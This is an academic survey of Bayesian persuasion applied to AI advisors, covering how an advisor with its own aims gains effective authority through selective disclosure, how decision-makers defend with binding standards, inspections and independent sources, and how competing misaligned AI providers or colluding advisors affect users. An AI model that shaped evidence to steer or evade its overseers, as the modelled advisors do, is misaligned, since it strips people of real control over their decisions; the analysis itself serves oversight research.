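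Advisors often use both methods, because a decision-maker can't choose an option she has never heard of. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. An official who sees three of fifty suppliers still has the right to choose any of the fifty, but her ability to use that right depends on how easily she could find out about the other 47.

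### An AI strategist without the right to decide

In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) studies how much an AI would gain from being in charge. The AI sets strategy for an organisation in which managers make separate decisions that need to fit together. It has either control, where the organisation carries out its choice, or influence, where it announces a recommendation and the manager decides. Gans assumes that the manager follows the recommendation with a fixed probability ρ, which he calls agreement, and otherwise uses her own judgement.

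Suppose the AI is right with probability s, the manager is right with probability m, and she follows its advice with probability ρ. A decision under influence is then right with probability ρs + (1 − ρ)m. Control would raise this to s, a gain of (1 − ρ)(s − m). In Gans's example of supply-chain planning, where data are plentiful, the AI is right 90% of the time, the manager is right 80% of the time, and she follows its advice 85% of the time, so control adds 1.5 percentage points. In his example of entering a new market, the AI is right 70% of the time and the manager 60%, but she follows its advice only 40% of the time, so control adds 6 points. Gans's figures are larger, 22% and 46% of the value of a right decision, because he values a recommendation the manager follows using her confidence in it instead of the AI's. He also counts benefits from better coordination.

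By either calculation, control adds less as agreement rises. Gans concludes that an AI needs the least formal authority where its analysis is strongest, since managers will follow it anyway. Control is also worth little when the AI has very little data, because it has nothing useful to contribute, so control is most valuable between these extremes. In the abstract of the revised version of *AI as Strategist* (2025), Gans describes credibility as a substitute for control and argues that a transparent AI can guide an organisation through influence, while an opaque one needs formal control for its expertise to have an effect.

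Gans calls the paper a thought experiment and warns that its contrast between data-driven machines and intuitive humans extrapolates from stereotypes. A more serious limit for the question of authority is that his AI shares the organisation's goal of maximising total revenue. He also assumes the probability that managers follow its advice, rather than deriving it from what they know about the AI.

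A biased advisor can gain from control even when the decision-maker always follows his recommendations. In the approval example, the official follows every recommendation, so ρ is 1, but the advisor would get 40 more approvals if he could decide himself. She always agrees because he recommends only what she will accept. How often people follow an AI's advice therefore shows how much an AI that shares their aims would gain from the right to decide, but it can badly understate how much an AI with different aims is restrained when people keep that right.

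### Measuring effective authority

Aghion and Tirole say that the key difficulty in testing their theory is measuring real authority. They suggest using questionnaires, checking whom past decisions benefited, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, and finding out whose favour others in the organisation seek. They warn that this count needs correcting, because subordinates don't propose what they expect their superiors to refuse.

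In the approval example, how often the official overrules the advisor doesn't show how much influence he has. She never overrules an advisor who uses his best policy, one who tells her the whole truth, or one who wants every project rejected and keeps quiet. Looking at who benefits can also mislead. If she were willing to approve projects at 25% confidence, she would approve all 100 without advice, so the advisor would get what he wants without having influenced her.

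Three other measures follow from persuasion theory. The figures below are illustrative calculations for the approval example, not results from the literature.

**The advisor's gain** is how much better he does than if he kept silent. An advisor who wants every project approved gains 60 approvals. An ally, who benefits whenever the decision-maker is right, tells her everything and raises her right decisions from 70 to 100, a gain of 30. By this measure, his help counts as power over her. A saboteur, who benefits whenever she is wrong, does best by saying nothing, so his gain is 0 even though he leaves her wrong about all 30 good projects.

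**The decision-maker's loss against full information.** Under her advisor's best policy, the official gets 70 decisions right instead of 100, so she loses 30. This measure is better because it assigns 0 to the ally and 30 to the saboteur. But she also loses 30 if the advisor wants every project rejected, if he knows nothing, or if she has no advisor, so it measures the harm to her from missing information, whatever the cause.

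**Aim reversal** counts the decisions that change when the advisor's aim is reversed but the official's prior, her payoffs and what he can investigate stay the same. Out of 100 projects, the official approves 60 if her advisor wants approval and none if he wants rejection, so reversing his aim changes 60 decisions. If he had the right to decide, it would change all 100.

The same test gives sensible answers when the advisor's position changes:

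| Situation | Approvals if he wants approval | Approvals if he wants rejection | Decisions that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| He holds the right to decide | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| She follows whatever he says, wrongly trusting his policy | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| He commits to a policy she knows | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| The same, but she learns the truth about 20% of files herself | 54 | 6 | 48 |
| The same, but she has her own source, right 80% of the time, which he can see | 50 | 10 | 40 |
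| He can't commit, and she knows it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She knows the truth about every project | 30 | 30 | 0 |

An advisor whom the decision-maker wrongly trusts has as much effective authority as one who holds the right to decide. If she checks a fifth of the files herself, he loses a fifth of his authority. This matches the factor 1 − E in Aghion and Tirole's formula, where E is one fifth here.

Aim reversal also reveals power that an advisor has no present reason to use. If the official needs only 25% confidence to approve a project, an advisor who wants approval gains nothing by speaking, so he keeps silent. If he wanted rejection instead, he could identify about 7 good projects for her to approve, which would lower her confidence in the other 93 to 25%. At that level she is indifferent and, by the usual assumption, does as he wishes, so she rejects them. Reversing his aim therefore changes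 about 93 decisions.

The score depends on which aim the test reverses. If the ally becomes a saboteur, the official goes from approving the 30 good projects to approving nothing, so 30 decisions change. If the advisor had the right to decide, all 100 would change, because the saboteur would reject every good project and approve every bad one. The advisor has considerable power over how many projects the official approves but less over whether her decisions are correct, because she can always fall back on her default of approving nothing.

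A tester also has to compare decisions one by one, because the number of approvals can stay the same when individual decisions change. Suppose two developers each submit half of the projects, 30% of each developer's projects are good, and the advisor wants one developer's projects approved and the other's rejected. He can get 30 of his favourite's projects approved and none of the rival's. If he starts to favour the rival instead, the official still approves 30 projects, but 60 of her decisions change.

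An organisation can rarely reverse a human advisor's aims while keeping everything else the same. With an AI, a tester can instruct two copies of the same system to pursue opposite aims, have them advise comparable groups of people on the same cases, and count the decisions that differ. A third group that gets no advice would show what people decide by default. If people know each copy's aim and how its advice relates to the facts, the test estimates how much authority the AI has over an informed decision-maker. If they believe both copies are neutral, the result also includes the effect of misplaced trust, and the measured authority could approach that of an advisor who holds the right to decide.

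## What a decision-maker can do to regain control

So far, the official in the approval example has only reacted to her advisor. He works out how much evidence she needs to approve a project and provides just that much, so she decides correctly on 70 projects in 100, the same as she would without him. She can do better by changing her standard for approval before he chooses his policy, or by learning something he doesn't control.

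### Binding herself to a stricter standard

Suppose the official declares, before the advisor orders his review, that she will approve only projects she thinks at least 90% likely to be good, and that she has no way to go back on this. A recommendation that leaves her at 50% now gets him nothing. He still recommends the 30 good projects, but he can add only about three bad ones. Under a standard t, he gets 30/t approvals in 100, and the share of her decisions that are right is

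$$1 - \frac{0.3\,(1-t)}{t}$$

| Standard (t) | Approved | Bad projects approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 97 |

This official keeps the benefit of the extra accuracy because she only acts as if she were stricter, and her payoffs haven't changed. If she truly minded bad approvals more, the approvals would be the same, but she would gain nothing from the advice by her own measure.

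She has to bind herself to the standard because she will later want to break it. If the advisor ignores the standard and supplies a review that leaves her 60% sure, approving is right 60% of the time and rejecting only 40%. He can foresee that she will approve, so announcing a standard she can drop changes nothing. Something outside her control has to hold her to it, such as a statute, or a colleague who must countersign and who cares about the standard. She also has to bind herself before the advisor commits to his policy. After that, a stricter standard can no longer improve the evidence and only makes her refuse projects she would rather approve.

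A standard can also be too strict for the evidence. Suppose the best possible review praises every good project and 5% of the bad ones. A favourable result leaves her 89.6% sure that a project is good. With a standard of 89%, she would be right about 96 projects in 100, but with a standard of 90%, she approves nothing and is right about only 70.

The standard must also work against the advisor's aim, so she needs to know what he wants. If he wants rejections and she sets a 90% standard for approval, he can say nothing and she will reject everything. She should instead commit to approving each project unless she is at least 90% sure that it is bad. He would then have to identify the bad projects and could get only about eight good ones rejected with them, so she would be right 92 times in 100. But if she used that rule with an advisor who wanted approvals, he would say nothing and she would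 approve all 100 projects, 70 of them bad.

### Making approval costly

A politician who can't bind herself to a rule can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) analyses a regulator who decides whether to keep a tax break, relying on a study commissioned by the industry's lobbyists. The numbers are the same as in the approval example, with keeping the tax break corresponding to approving the project. Before the lobbyists commission the study, the regulator promises to end the tax break, so keeping it would lower her payoff by κ through lost credibility. She then keeps it only if she believes the probability that this is the right decision is at least (1 + κ)/2.

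With κ at 0.5, her threshold rises to 75%. She keeps the tax break in 40 cases out of 100 and decides correctly in 90. But she loses 0.5 in each of those 40 cases, which brings her payoff back down to 70. Tsakas and colleagues prove that the gain in accuracy and the cost cancel exactly for any fixed cost that still leaves persuasion possible. The binding standard avoids this loss because it penalises only approvals on weak evidence, which she never gives. But someone else has to see the evidence to enforce that penalty, whereas any voter can see that she broke a promise.

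If keeping the promise also earns her some credit with voters, her net gain equals that credit. She can also gain without any credit if the penalty is uncertain when the lobbyists choose their study. In Tsakas and colleagues' example, she asks for a legal opinion that will arrive later. There is a 50% chance that it will be against the tax break, and granting the tax break anyway would then carry a penalty of 1, as much as a right decision is worth. Otherwise, the opinion will contain no objection.

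The lobbyists can commission the usual slanted study, which recommends the tax break in 60 cases, but she will follow it only when the lawyers don't object, so they get the tax break in 30. Or they can commission a fully accurate study, which recommends it in 30 cases and persuades her whatever the lawyers say. Both studies are equally good for the lobbyists, and the model assumes that they then pick the one she prefers. (If an objection were slightly more likely, they would strictly prefer the accurate study.) With the accurate study, she is right every time and pays the cost in 15 cases, for a payoff of 85. The best design keeps the 50% chance of no cost and spreads the other 50% evenly over costs from 0 to 1, which raises her payoff to 92.5. The published version, *Resisting persuasion* (2021), keeps the central finding that random costs can raise her payoff but fixed costs cannot.

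She may also be able to bargain after hearing the advisor's message. In *Bayesian Persuasion Followed by Receiver’s Mechanism Design*, Yamashita and Zhu (2021) let her offer a screening contract, a menu of terms designed so that the advisor's choice reveals more of what he knows. They find that this can leave both parties better off than ordinary persuasion. Such a menu would not work on the advisor in the approval example unless its terms depended on how a project turned out, because he wants approval equally for good and bad projects and would otherwise choose the same terms for both.

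### Keeping her standard secret

An official who can neither bind herself nor impose a cost may still be able to hide how much evidence she requires. If the advisor thinks her threshold for approval is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that she approves at a belief of p is p. Her beliefs average 30% under any disclosure policy, so he always expects her to approve 30% of cases. He can no longer slant the outcome, but he also has no reason to inform her unless he cares at least slightly about her payoff, in which case he will tell her everything.

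He might try to get round this by asking for her standard and tailoring the evidence to her answer. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, prove that this gains him nothing over a single review that he would show to anyone. Their 2016 working paper sets out the argument, which rests on how her expected payoff varies with her standard. For any fixed way of responding to the evidence, that payoff falls in a straight line as her standard rises. She picks the best response, so the graph of her payoff is the upper edge of a set of straight lines and is therefore convex. It also lies between her payoffs with no information and with full information. One public review can produce any convex curve between those limits, so asking for her standard adds nothing. The result requires a yes-or-no decision and payoffs that are linear in the state, and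 it can fail otherwise.

In the same model, quality may vary continuously, and the advisor's uncertainty about the decision-maker's standard may have a typical single-peaked shape, such as a bell curve. In that case, his best review reveals the exact quality if it is below some cutoff, and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. If all her possible standards rise by the same amount, the cutoff rises too and he reveals more, so a decision-maker known to be reluctant gets better information.

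A decision-maker will struggle to keep her threshold secret if her job leaves a record of her decisions. An advisor who has seen a thousand past decisions, and the files behind them, can estimate the threshold closely.

### A private test of her own

The official may instead know something about the projects themselves. Bergemann and Morris's results, described earlier, imply that a weak source, one that is right 65% of the time, helps her if the advisor can't see its reports but not if he can.

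Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal Information Disclosure: A Linear Programming Approach*, shows this with a school that designs its grades and an employer who also interviews the student in private. The school knows how reliable the interview is but not how it went. Applied to the approval example, his method gives these results per 100 projects:

| How often her test is right | Approved, if the advisor sees the result | Right decisions | Approved, if he doesn't | Right decisions |
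|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 65% | 60 | 70 | 46 | 84 |
| 70% | 60 | 70 | 43 | 87 |
| 75% | 55 | 75 | 44 | 75 |
| 80% | 50 | 80 | 43 | 80 |
| 90% | 40 | 90 | 39 | 90 |

When the decision-maker has a hidden test that is right 65% of the time, the advisor wants her to approve the projects he recommends even if the test is unfavourable. He therefore makes sure that 65% of them are good. After an unfavourable result, her belief that the project is good falls to 50%, and she still approves. After a favourable result, it rises to 78%, and she gains because this is well above the level she needs to approve.

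Once the test is right more than about 71% of the time, he changes his approach. Getting her approval despite a bad result now takes too many good projects, so he mostly sends weaker groups of files and counts on some of them passing the test. With a test that is right 75% of the time, most files come from a group that is only 25% good. She approves those that pass, since a pass raises her belief to exactly 50%. She is now right 75% of the time, no more often than with the test alone, so his advice no longer helps her. She would do better with a test that is right 70% of the time than with one that is right 85% of the time. In Kolotilin's own example, where 20% of students are strong, the employer's payoff drops at the same point to what he would get by hiring nobody. Kolotilin suggests that unreliable job interviews may therefore benefit employers, because they lead schools to grade more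 informatively.

Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, find a similar surplus when quality can take many values. A shopping platform wants a customer to buy a product whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buying is worth the quality minus 0.75 to her. If she has no information of her own, the platform tells her only whether quality is above 0.5, and she gains nothing on average. If she instead has a private impression that is more often favourable for better products, the platform's best policy separates qualities around 0.75 from those further out in both directions. She buys the first group whatever her impression, and the second only if her impression is favourable. A message that persuades her despite an unfavourable impression is more than she needs when her impression is favourable, so in that case she gains on average from buying the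 first group. The very best products are in the second group, and they are the most likely to give her a favourable impression.

### Paying for an investigation

Aghion and Tirole's principal investigates without waiting for her agent's proposal. If the official can instead wait for the advisor's recommendation before deciding whether to investigate, the option may help her even if she never uses it. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to her, and for 0.1 she can hire an engineer, whom the advisor doesn't control, to find out the truth about any file. She will pay whenever her chance of error exceeds 10%, which is when her belief that the project is good lies between 10% and 90%. If the engineer investigates, only good projects get approved, so the advisor prefers to make his recommendations 90% reliable, which is enough to stop her from checking. She then never hires the engineer, and out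 of 100 files the advisor gets 33 approved and she decides 97 correctly.

The outcome is the same as under a binding 90% standard, but she doesn't have to commit to one, because at a belief of 60% she would want to check. In general, an investigation that costs c works like a standard of 1 − c, as long as c is below 0.5. If the advisor can raise the cost to 0.3, perhaps by making the files harder to read, he gets 43 approvals and she is right 87 times. A manager who noticed that the engineer never did anything might dismiss the engineer to save money, and the official would then be right only 70 times again.

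Her ability to investigate can also leave her worse off. Suppose an ally wants her to decide correctly but has to spend 0.05 per file to prepare a full report. If she can't investigate, he prepares it, because otherwise she would be wrong 30% of the time. She is then always right and pays nothing. If she can hire the engineer for 0.1, the ally knows she will do so whenever he says nothing, so he doesn't prepare the report. She is still always right, but she pays 0.1 for every file.

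### When advice stops an investigation

Matysková and Montes study an advisor who designs his information expecting that the decision-maker may investigate further, which takes effort. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, contrast that work with their own model, in which the AI has no aim. It sends a signal whose reliability the decision-maker knows, and she chooses what else to find out before acting. Her effort depends on how much uncertainty her investigation removes. Chen and colleagues measure the quality of her final decisions without subtracting this effort, since an employer or patient usually sees only the decision.

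In the main example, a clinician must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment has a value of 3 for the 10% of patients with severe cases, 1 for the 30% with mild cases, and −3 for the 60% for whom it is unsuitable.

| | Value of decisions | Cost of investigating | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.364 | 0.244 | 0.120 |
| AI identifies every severe case | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

Without the AI, the clinician investigates, partly because she might find a severe case. Once the AI has identified the severe cases, the remaining patients are one-third mild and two-thirds unsuitable, and looking for the mild ones is no longer worth her effort. She treats only the severe cases. Her decisions are 17.6% worse, although the AI made no errors and she interpreted its output correctly. She is better off because she is spared the work, but the mild patients she would otherwise have found are worse off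 because they go untreated.

Chen and colleagues prove that advice can never lower decision quality in this way if quality is a convex function of the belief she holds when she starts investigating. If the function isn't convex, some signal with only two messages will lower quality. With two states and the kind of cost they assume, the function is always convex, so harm requires at least three states.

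That guarantee depends on the form of the cost, and it fails here because the engineer charges a flat fee however little is left to learn. Without the advisor, the official would have every file checked and be right in all 100 cases, at a cost of 10. With him, she is right in 97 and pays nothing, so her decisions get slightly worse even though there are only two states.

They also show that whenever harmful advice is possible, decision quality can fall before it rises as the advice becomes more informative, and that making the advice easier to interpret can lower quality too. They recommend that anyone auditing an AI system record how much follow-up testing and verification people do, as well as what they decide. An advisor with his own aim would have a further reason to give the decision-maker just enough information to stop her looking for more.

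### Limiting what the advisor can learn

The official could restrict what the advisor can find out instead of learning more herself. Shota Ichihashi analyses this defence in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (2019). In the approval example, limiting what the advisor can learn about quality doesn't help her by itself. Suppose he can use only the cruder review from the first section, which praises 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If he must pass on its results unaltered, she is right 80 times in 100. But if he may blur them, he can add about 12 of the unfavourable files to the 38 favourable ones, so that only 50% of the combined group is good. He then gets 50 approvals instead of 60, but she is right only 70 times, the same as without the limit. The limit would hurt her if he turned out to be an ally, since he could no longer tell her the whole truth.

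The decision-maker can gain much more by keeping the advisor from learning which of his recommendations will be inspected. Suppose inspectors will later examine half of all approved projects, and the advisor gets 1 for each approval but loses 3 for each bad project they find. If he knows which projects they will examine, he recommends the 30 good ones and 30 bad ones that will escape inspection, and she is right 70 times. If he can't know, he gets 1 for each bad approval but loses 1.5 on average, so he recommends only the good projects and she is right every time.

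### Which defences need an independent source

The binding standard, the cost attached to approval and the secret threshold all rely on the official's right to decide. With each, she makes her approval harder to get and the advisor responds with better evidence, so she doesn't need to know anything about a project beyond what he tells her. By the aim-reversal measure from the previous section, a 90% standard cuts the advisor's authority from 60 decisions in 100 to 33.

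These defences all fail if the official is wrong about the advisor's policy. If he recommends every project and she wrongly trusts him, she can apply her 90% standard faithfully and still approve all 100 projects.

The private test, the engineer and the inspectors all depend on a source of facts that the advisor doesn't control, and a second advisor might serve as one. Such a source can also reveal that the advisor's stated policy is false. If the advisor has been recommending every project and the official has the engineer check ten at random, the chance that eight or more are good is less than 1 in 500.

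## Several advisors with different aims

Suppose the official in the approval example takes on a second advisor, who gets 1 when she rejects a project and 0 when she approves it. Like the first, he can order any test, must report the result in full, and doesn't care whether she decides correctly. Legal systems often rely on such rivals. In their slides on *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica cite media ownership regulation, First Amendment law and adversarial courts as part of a long tradition that expects competition among persuaders to increase information.

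### How rivals undo each other's concealment

The first advisor's best policy sorts the projects into 40 that the official knows are bad and a pile of 60, half good and half bad, which she approves. His rival can order a test that identifies one good project in the pile. The other 59 then include 29 good projects and 30 bad ones, so she believes each has a 49% chance of being good. She rejects them all and approves only the project the rival identified.

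The first advisor can respond by revealing that one of the 59 projects is bad. That leaves 29 good and 29 bad, and the decision-maker approves all 58. The rival then reveals another good one, and so on. As long as a pile contains both kinds of project, one of the advisors can gain by revealing a little more about it. This stops only when the decision-maker knows whether each project is good or bad, and then she approves the 30 good projects and rejects the rest.

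In the model, the advisors choose their policies simultaneously, so this exchange never happens. It still explains why less than full disclosure cannot be a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. Full disclosure is an equilibrium because neither advisor can take back what the other reveals.

### The condition behind the result

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, study this kind of competition for any number of advisors with any preferences. Their results rest on the fact that, when the others' policies are fixed, an advisor can't make the decision-maker less informed than those policies make her, but he can produce any more informative outcome if he has a rich enough choice of tests. In particular, he must be able to correlate his test with the others', as the rival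 did when he tested only projects in the pile of 60.

A set of posteriors is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no advisor wants to split any of them further, which means that every advisor's payoff equals its concave closure at each one. The advisor who wants approval has no reason to split a belief of 0% or one of at least 50%. Of these, his rival would also keep only 0% and 100%, because he gains from splitting any belief from 50% up to but not including 100%.

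Gentzkow and Kamenica consider three ways of increasing competition: stopping advisors from colluding, adding more of them, and making their aims less alike. There are usually several equilibria, so they compare whole sets of outcomes and find that none of the three changes makes the set less informative. If some advisors have exactly opposed interests and their payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in the decision-maker's belief, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

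Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that the effect of competition is otherwise ambiguous. They identify a condition on the available tests that is necessary and sufficient for competing advisors to be no less informative than colluding ones, whatever their preferences. The rich choice of tests described above satisfies this condition.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that competing advisors reveal more information. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye compared one advisor with two competing advisors who revealed information publicly, one after the other, and found that the two revealed more in total.

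### When another advisor doesn't help

Suppose an engineering firm has graded all 100 projects under code numbers. The first advisor holds the grades, and his rival holds the list that matches codes to projects. The rival withholds his list so that the official can't use the grades and rejects every project. Her decision is right for 70 projects, the same number as with no advisors. The first advisor can't prevent this, because nothing he could publish would help her without the list.

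Even an honest new advisor can leave the decision-maker worse off. Suppose an honest colleague improves the official's private test so that it is right 75% of the time instead of 70%. As the previous section explained, the original advisor then mostly stops trying to make his messages persuasive enough to outweigh a bad result, and her right decisions fall from 87 to 75. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition fails here because he can't see the test result and so can't make his messages depend on it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* also identifies settings in which more advisors, or better outside information, can harm the decision-maker.

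Sometimes each advisor can reveal information only about their own proposal. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) finds that each advisor then discloses more as the number of competitors grows, but that full disclosure occurs only in the limit as that number goes to infinity.

For competition to help the official, the rivals also have to know about each other. If the second advisor thinks he is the only one, he says nothing, because the official rejects projects by default. If the first thinks the same, he orders his usual review. The official then approves 60 projects and makes the right decision 70 times, counting rejections. Collina and colleagues give a similar example in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each choose a policy as if the other didn't exist, and the judge does no better than if she had heard neither.

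### Competition between misaligned AI providers

The main part of "Emergent Alignment via Competition" concerns a user who can consult several AI models, none of which shares her aims. Collina and colleagues assume that a weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to hers. Let u(a, y) be her payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that, for every action and state,

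$$\left|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The set of all such weighted averages is the *convex hull* of the providers' payoffs, and ε measures how far the user's payoff lies from it. She doesn't need to know the weights.

In their example, a doctor consults models built by drug companies. Each model favours better treatments but also its own company's drug. Suppose a treatment benefits the patient by between 0 and 0.6, and each of two companies gets a payoff equal to that benefit, plus 0.4 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of the two payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.2 for either drug, so the extra 0.2 doesn't change which drug ranks higher. With c = −0.2, the average matches the doctor's payoff and ε is 0.

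Now suppose physiotherapy is a third option that nobody in the market sells. The average adds 0.2 to each drug and nothing to physiotherapy. The best choice of c is then −0.1, which leaves ε at 0.1.

Collina and colleagues prove three guarantees, each of which holds in every equilibrium:

| What the user does | Further assumption | Her payoff is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to every model and responds as well as possible | A perfectly aligned model could lead her to the best action | What that model would give her, minus 2ε |
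| Talks to every model, reports her beliefs honestly, and is more likely to pick better actions but doesn't always pick the best | Her information and the models' are substitutes: each is worth less to someone who has the other | The best possible with everyone's information, minus 2ε and terms for estimation errors and imperfect choices |
| Evaluates every model, then uses only the best one | None | What a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε |

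All three proofs use the same idea. In equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to the policy that a perfectly aligned model would use. If the switch would have the same effect whichever provider made it, the weighted average of the providers' payoffs wouldn't rise either. That average is within ε of the user's payoff, so she could gain at most 2ε from the switch. The switch would give her everything an aligned model could, so her equilibrium payoff is already within 2ε of that. The further assumptions in the table make the effect of the switch the same, or nearly the same, for every provider. When she uses only one model, the proof needs no such assumption, because any provider who made the switch would become the one she uses.

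With two possible actions, the bounds stated for the second guarantee ensure that her estimation error is below 0.1 with 95% probability only after more than 100 trillion rounds of conversation. These are worst-case bounds, and real conversations may do much better.

The convex-hull condition is sufficient but not necessary for competition to work. In the approval example, neither rival cares whether a project is good, so no weighted average of their payoffs resembles the official's. The smallest possible ε is 0.5, so the "minus 2ε" guarantee gives her no protection. Yet competition between the rivals still gives her full information.

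They would also inform her fully if she used only the more accurate of the two. An advisor who makes her right 71 times in 100 can get between 1 and 59 projects approved. If the rival offers that accuracy with 1 approval, the first advisor can offer 72 right decisions with 58 approvals. The rival can then offer 73 with 3, and they keep offering more right decisions until one offers 100. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) also studies a decision-maker who picks one advisor. It shows that she gets the whole benefit of the information in every equilibrium if the advisors are even slightly uncertain about each other's preferences. Collina and colleagues point out that this result also relies on some chance that each advisor is perfectly aligned with her, which their own condition doesn't require.

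### Testing the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of models matches a person's preferences better than the best single model does. They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the mean squared error on the rest.

For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, the "person" was a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, told to judge 1,000 scenarios like an ordinary person using common sense. The 100 imperfect copies used reworded versions of those instructions. The best weighted combination had an error about 52% lower than the best single copy's. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the "person" was the average of real viewers' ratings, and the copies used 100 versions of an instruction to rate films like an average viewer. The error fell by about 71% with weights that added up to 1, and by about 75% without that restriction. A simple average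 did worse than the best single copy, so the choice of weights mattered.

OpinionQA contains answers to American opinion surveys from individual people and nine language models. Here too, the best combination of models with non-negative weights consistently matched people's answers better than the best single model, and the error generally fell as more models were available.

These results show that a mixture can be much closer to a person's preferences than any of its parts. But the theorems assume that the largest error over all actions and states is small, whereas the experiments measured the average squared error. A mixture with a low average error can still be badly wrong about one important treatment. The ETHICS and MovieLens experiments also varied a model's instructions, so they reveal little about the commercial aims of competing companies.

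Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one provider, using up to six providers and small payoff tables. Even in her worst equilibrium, the user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound. Going from one provider to two usually improved her payoff significantly.

### When the client also asks an AI

A human advisor may change what he says if he expects his client to check it with an AI. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, study an advisor who wants the client's final figure to be as close as possible to a target T. She starts with an estimate m, hears his recommendation A, and with probability q also gets a figure s from an AI. She then takes a weighted average of the figures she has. The advisor can predict s but doesn't know whether she will ask for it. His best recommendation is

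$$A = T + \frac{T-m}{k} + \Delta\,(T-s), \qquad \Delta = \left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)\frac{q\,t}{(1-q)(1+t)^2+q}$$

Here k is the weight she gives his figure relative to her own estimate, and t is the weight she gives the AI's figure relative to the other two combined. The second term of A offsets her own estimate, and the third offsets the AI's figure.

Suppose the client and the AI both think a budget should be 100, the advisor wants 130, and she gives every figure equal weight:

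| Chance that she asks the AI | He recommends | Her budget if she doesn't ask | Her budget if she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 130 | – |
| 50% | 169 | 135 | 123 |
| 100% | 190 | – | 130 |

If the decision-maker always asks the AI, the advisor gets exactly the budget he wants, just as he would if she never asked. His expected loss is highest when she asks 60% of the time, because no single recommendation gets him that budget both when she asks and when she doesn't. He also takes an unavoidable loss if he can't fully predict the AI's answer. This uncertainty limits his influence if he is biased, but makes her decision worse if the budget he wants is the correct one.

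He can exaggerate this freely only because the client believes his figure. A client who understood his strategy would discount the figure, as the official discounted overstated budgets in the cheap-talk model.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, using prepared figures labelled as coming from a city's AI system or from a personal AI. When participants saw both, they weighted their own first estimate at 0.35, the city's system at 0.37 and the personal AI at 0.28 in their final forecasts. In other rounds, they had to type a code to see the personal AI's figure. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but only 25% with a ten-character code, partly because many attempts to enter the longer code failed, and 20 of the 69 never obtained it. The tasks also changed from round to round, so the code's length may not explain the whole drop.

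When the city's system exaggerated to offset the personal AI's error, the average error of the final forecasts was 24.9, compared with 30.3 without the adjustment. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the experiment doesn't establish that the adjustment helped.

### Shared errors, shared bias and collusion

Competing advisors can reveal only what they can find out. Suppose two AI reviewers learned from the same records, in which 10 of the 70 bad projects look exactly like good ones. Competition makes both disclose everything they know, but the official still approves 40 projects, including 10 bad ones. She is right about 90 of the 100 projects, and a third reviewer trained on the same records wouldn't help. The guarantees of Collina and colleagues don't rule out these 10 mistakes, because they compare her payoff with the best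 she could do using what she and the models know.

Shared training can also give models the same bias. Collina and colleagues show that if each provider aims for the user's preferences and misses at random, averaging many models brings ε close to 0. With two actions and two states, about 250 models give a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. But they assume that the models' errors are independent and average to zero. If every model overvalues drugs by the same amount, adding more models doesn't reduce the bias.

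A single model with the opposite bias may be enough to correct a bias that the other models share. Suppose nine models each add 0.4 to the value of any drug, and one, built by physiotherapists, adds 0.4 to the value of physiotherapy. If the user gives half the total weight to the nine and half to the one, the biases cancel exactly. One provider with the opposite bias can therefore protect a user better than many similar providers.

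In the approval example, a second advisor who also wants approval adds no such protection. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, since neither advisor can undo it alone, but the policy with 60 approvals is also an equilibrium, and both advisors prefer it. An opposing advisor also stops providing protection if he comes to want approval.

Opposed advisors may collude if they can pay each other. Suppose each approval is worth 2 to the first advisor and each rejection is worth 1 to his rival. Competition leads to 30 approvals. If the rival kept quiet, there would be 60, so the first advisor would gain 60 and the rival would lose 30. Both would be better off if the first advisor paid the rival 45 to keep quiet, but the official would make 70 right decisions instead of 100.

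This kind of deal doesn't work if the convex-hull condition holds exactly with equal weights. The providers' total payoff then rises and falls with the user's, so harming her leaves them less to share, and no set of payments can make them all better off. In the doctor's example, the two drug companies can't both gain by misleading her about which drug is better, but once physiotherapy is an option, both can gain by steering patients away from it.

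### Finding the equilibrium

All these guarantees describe what happens in equilibrium, which advisors may never reach. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies several advisors who choose their policies independently. Yachbes and Tardos report that the paper proves that even finding one advisor's best response to the others is NP-hard, and that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. Both terms mean that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

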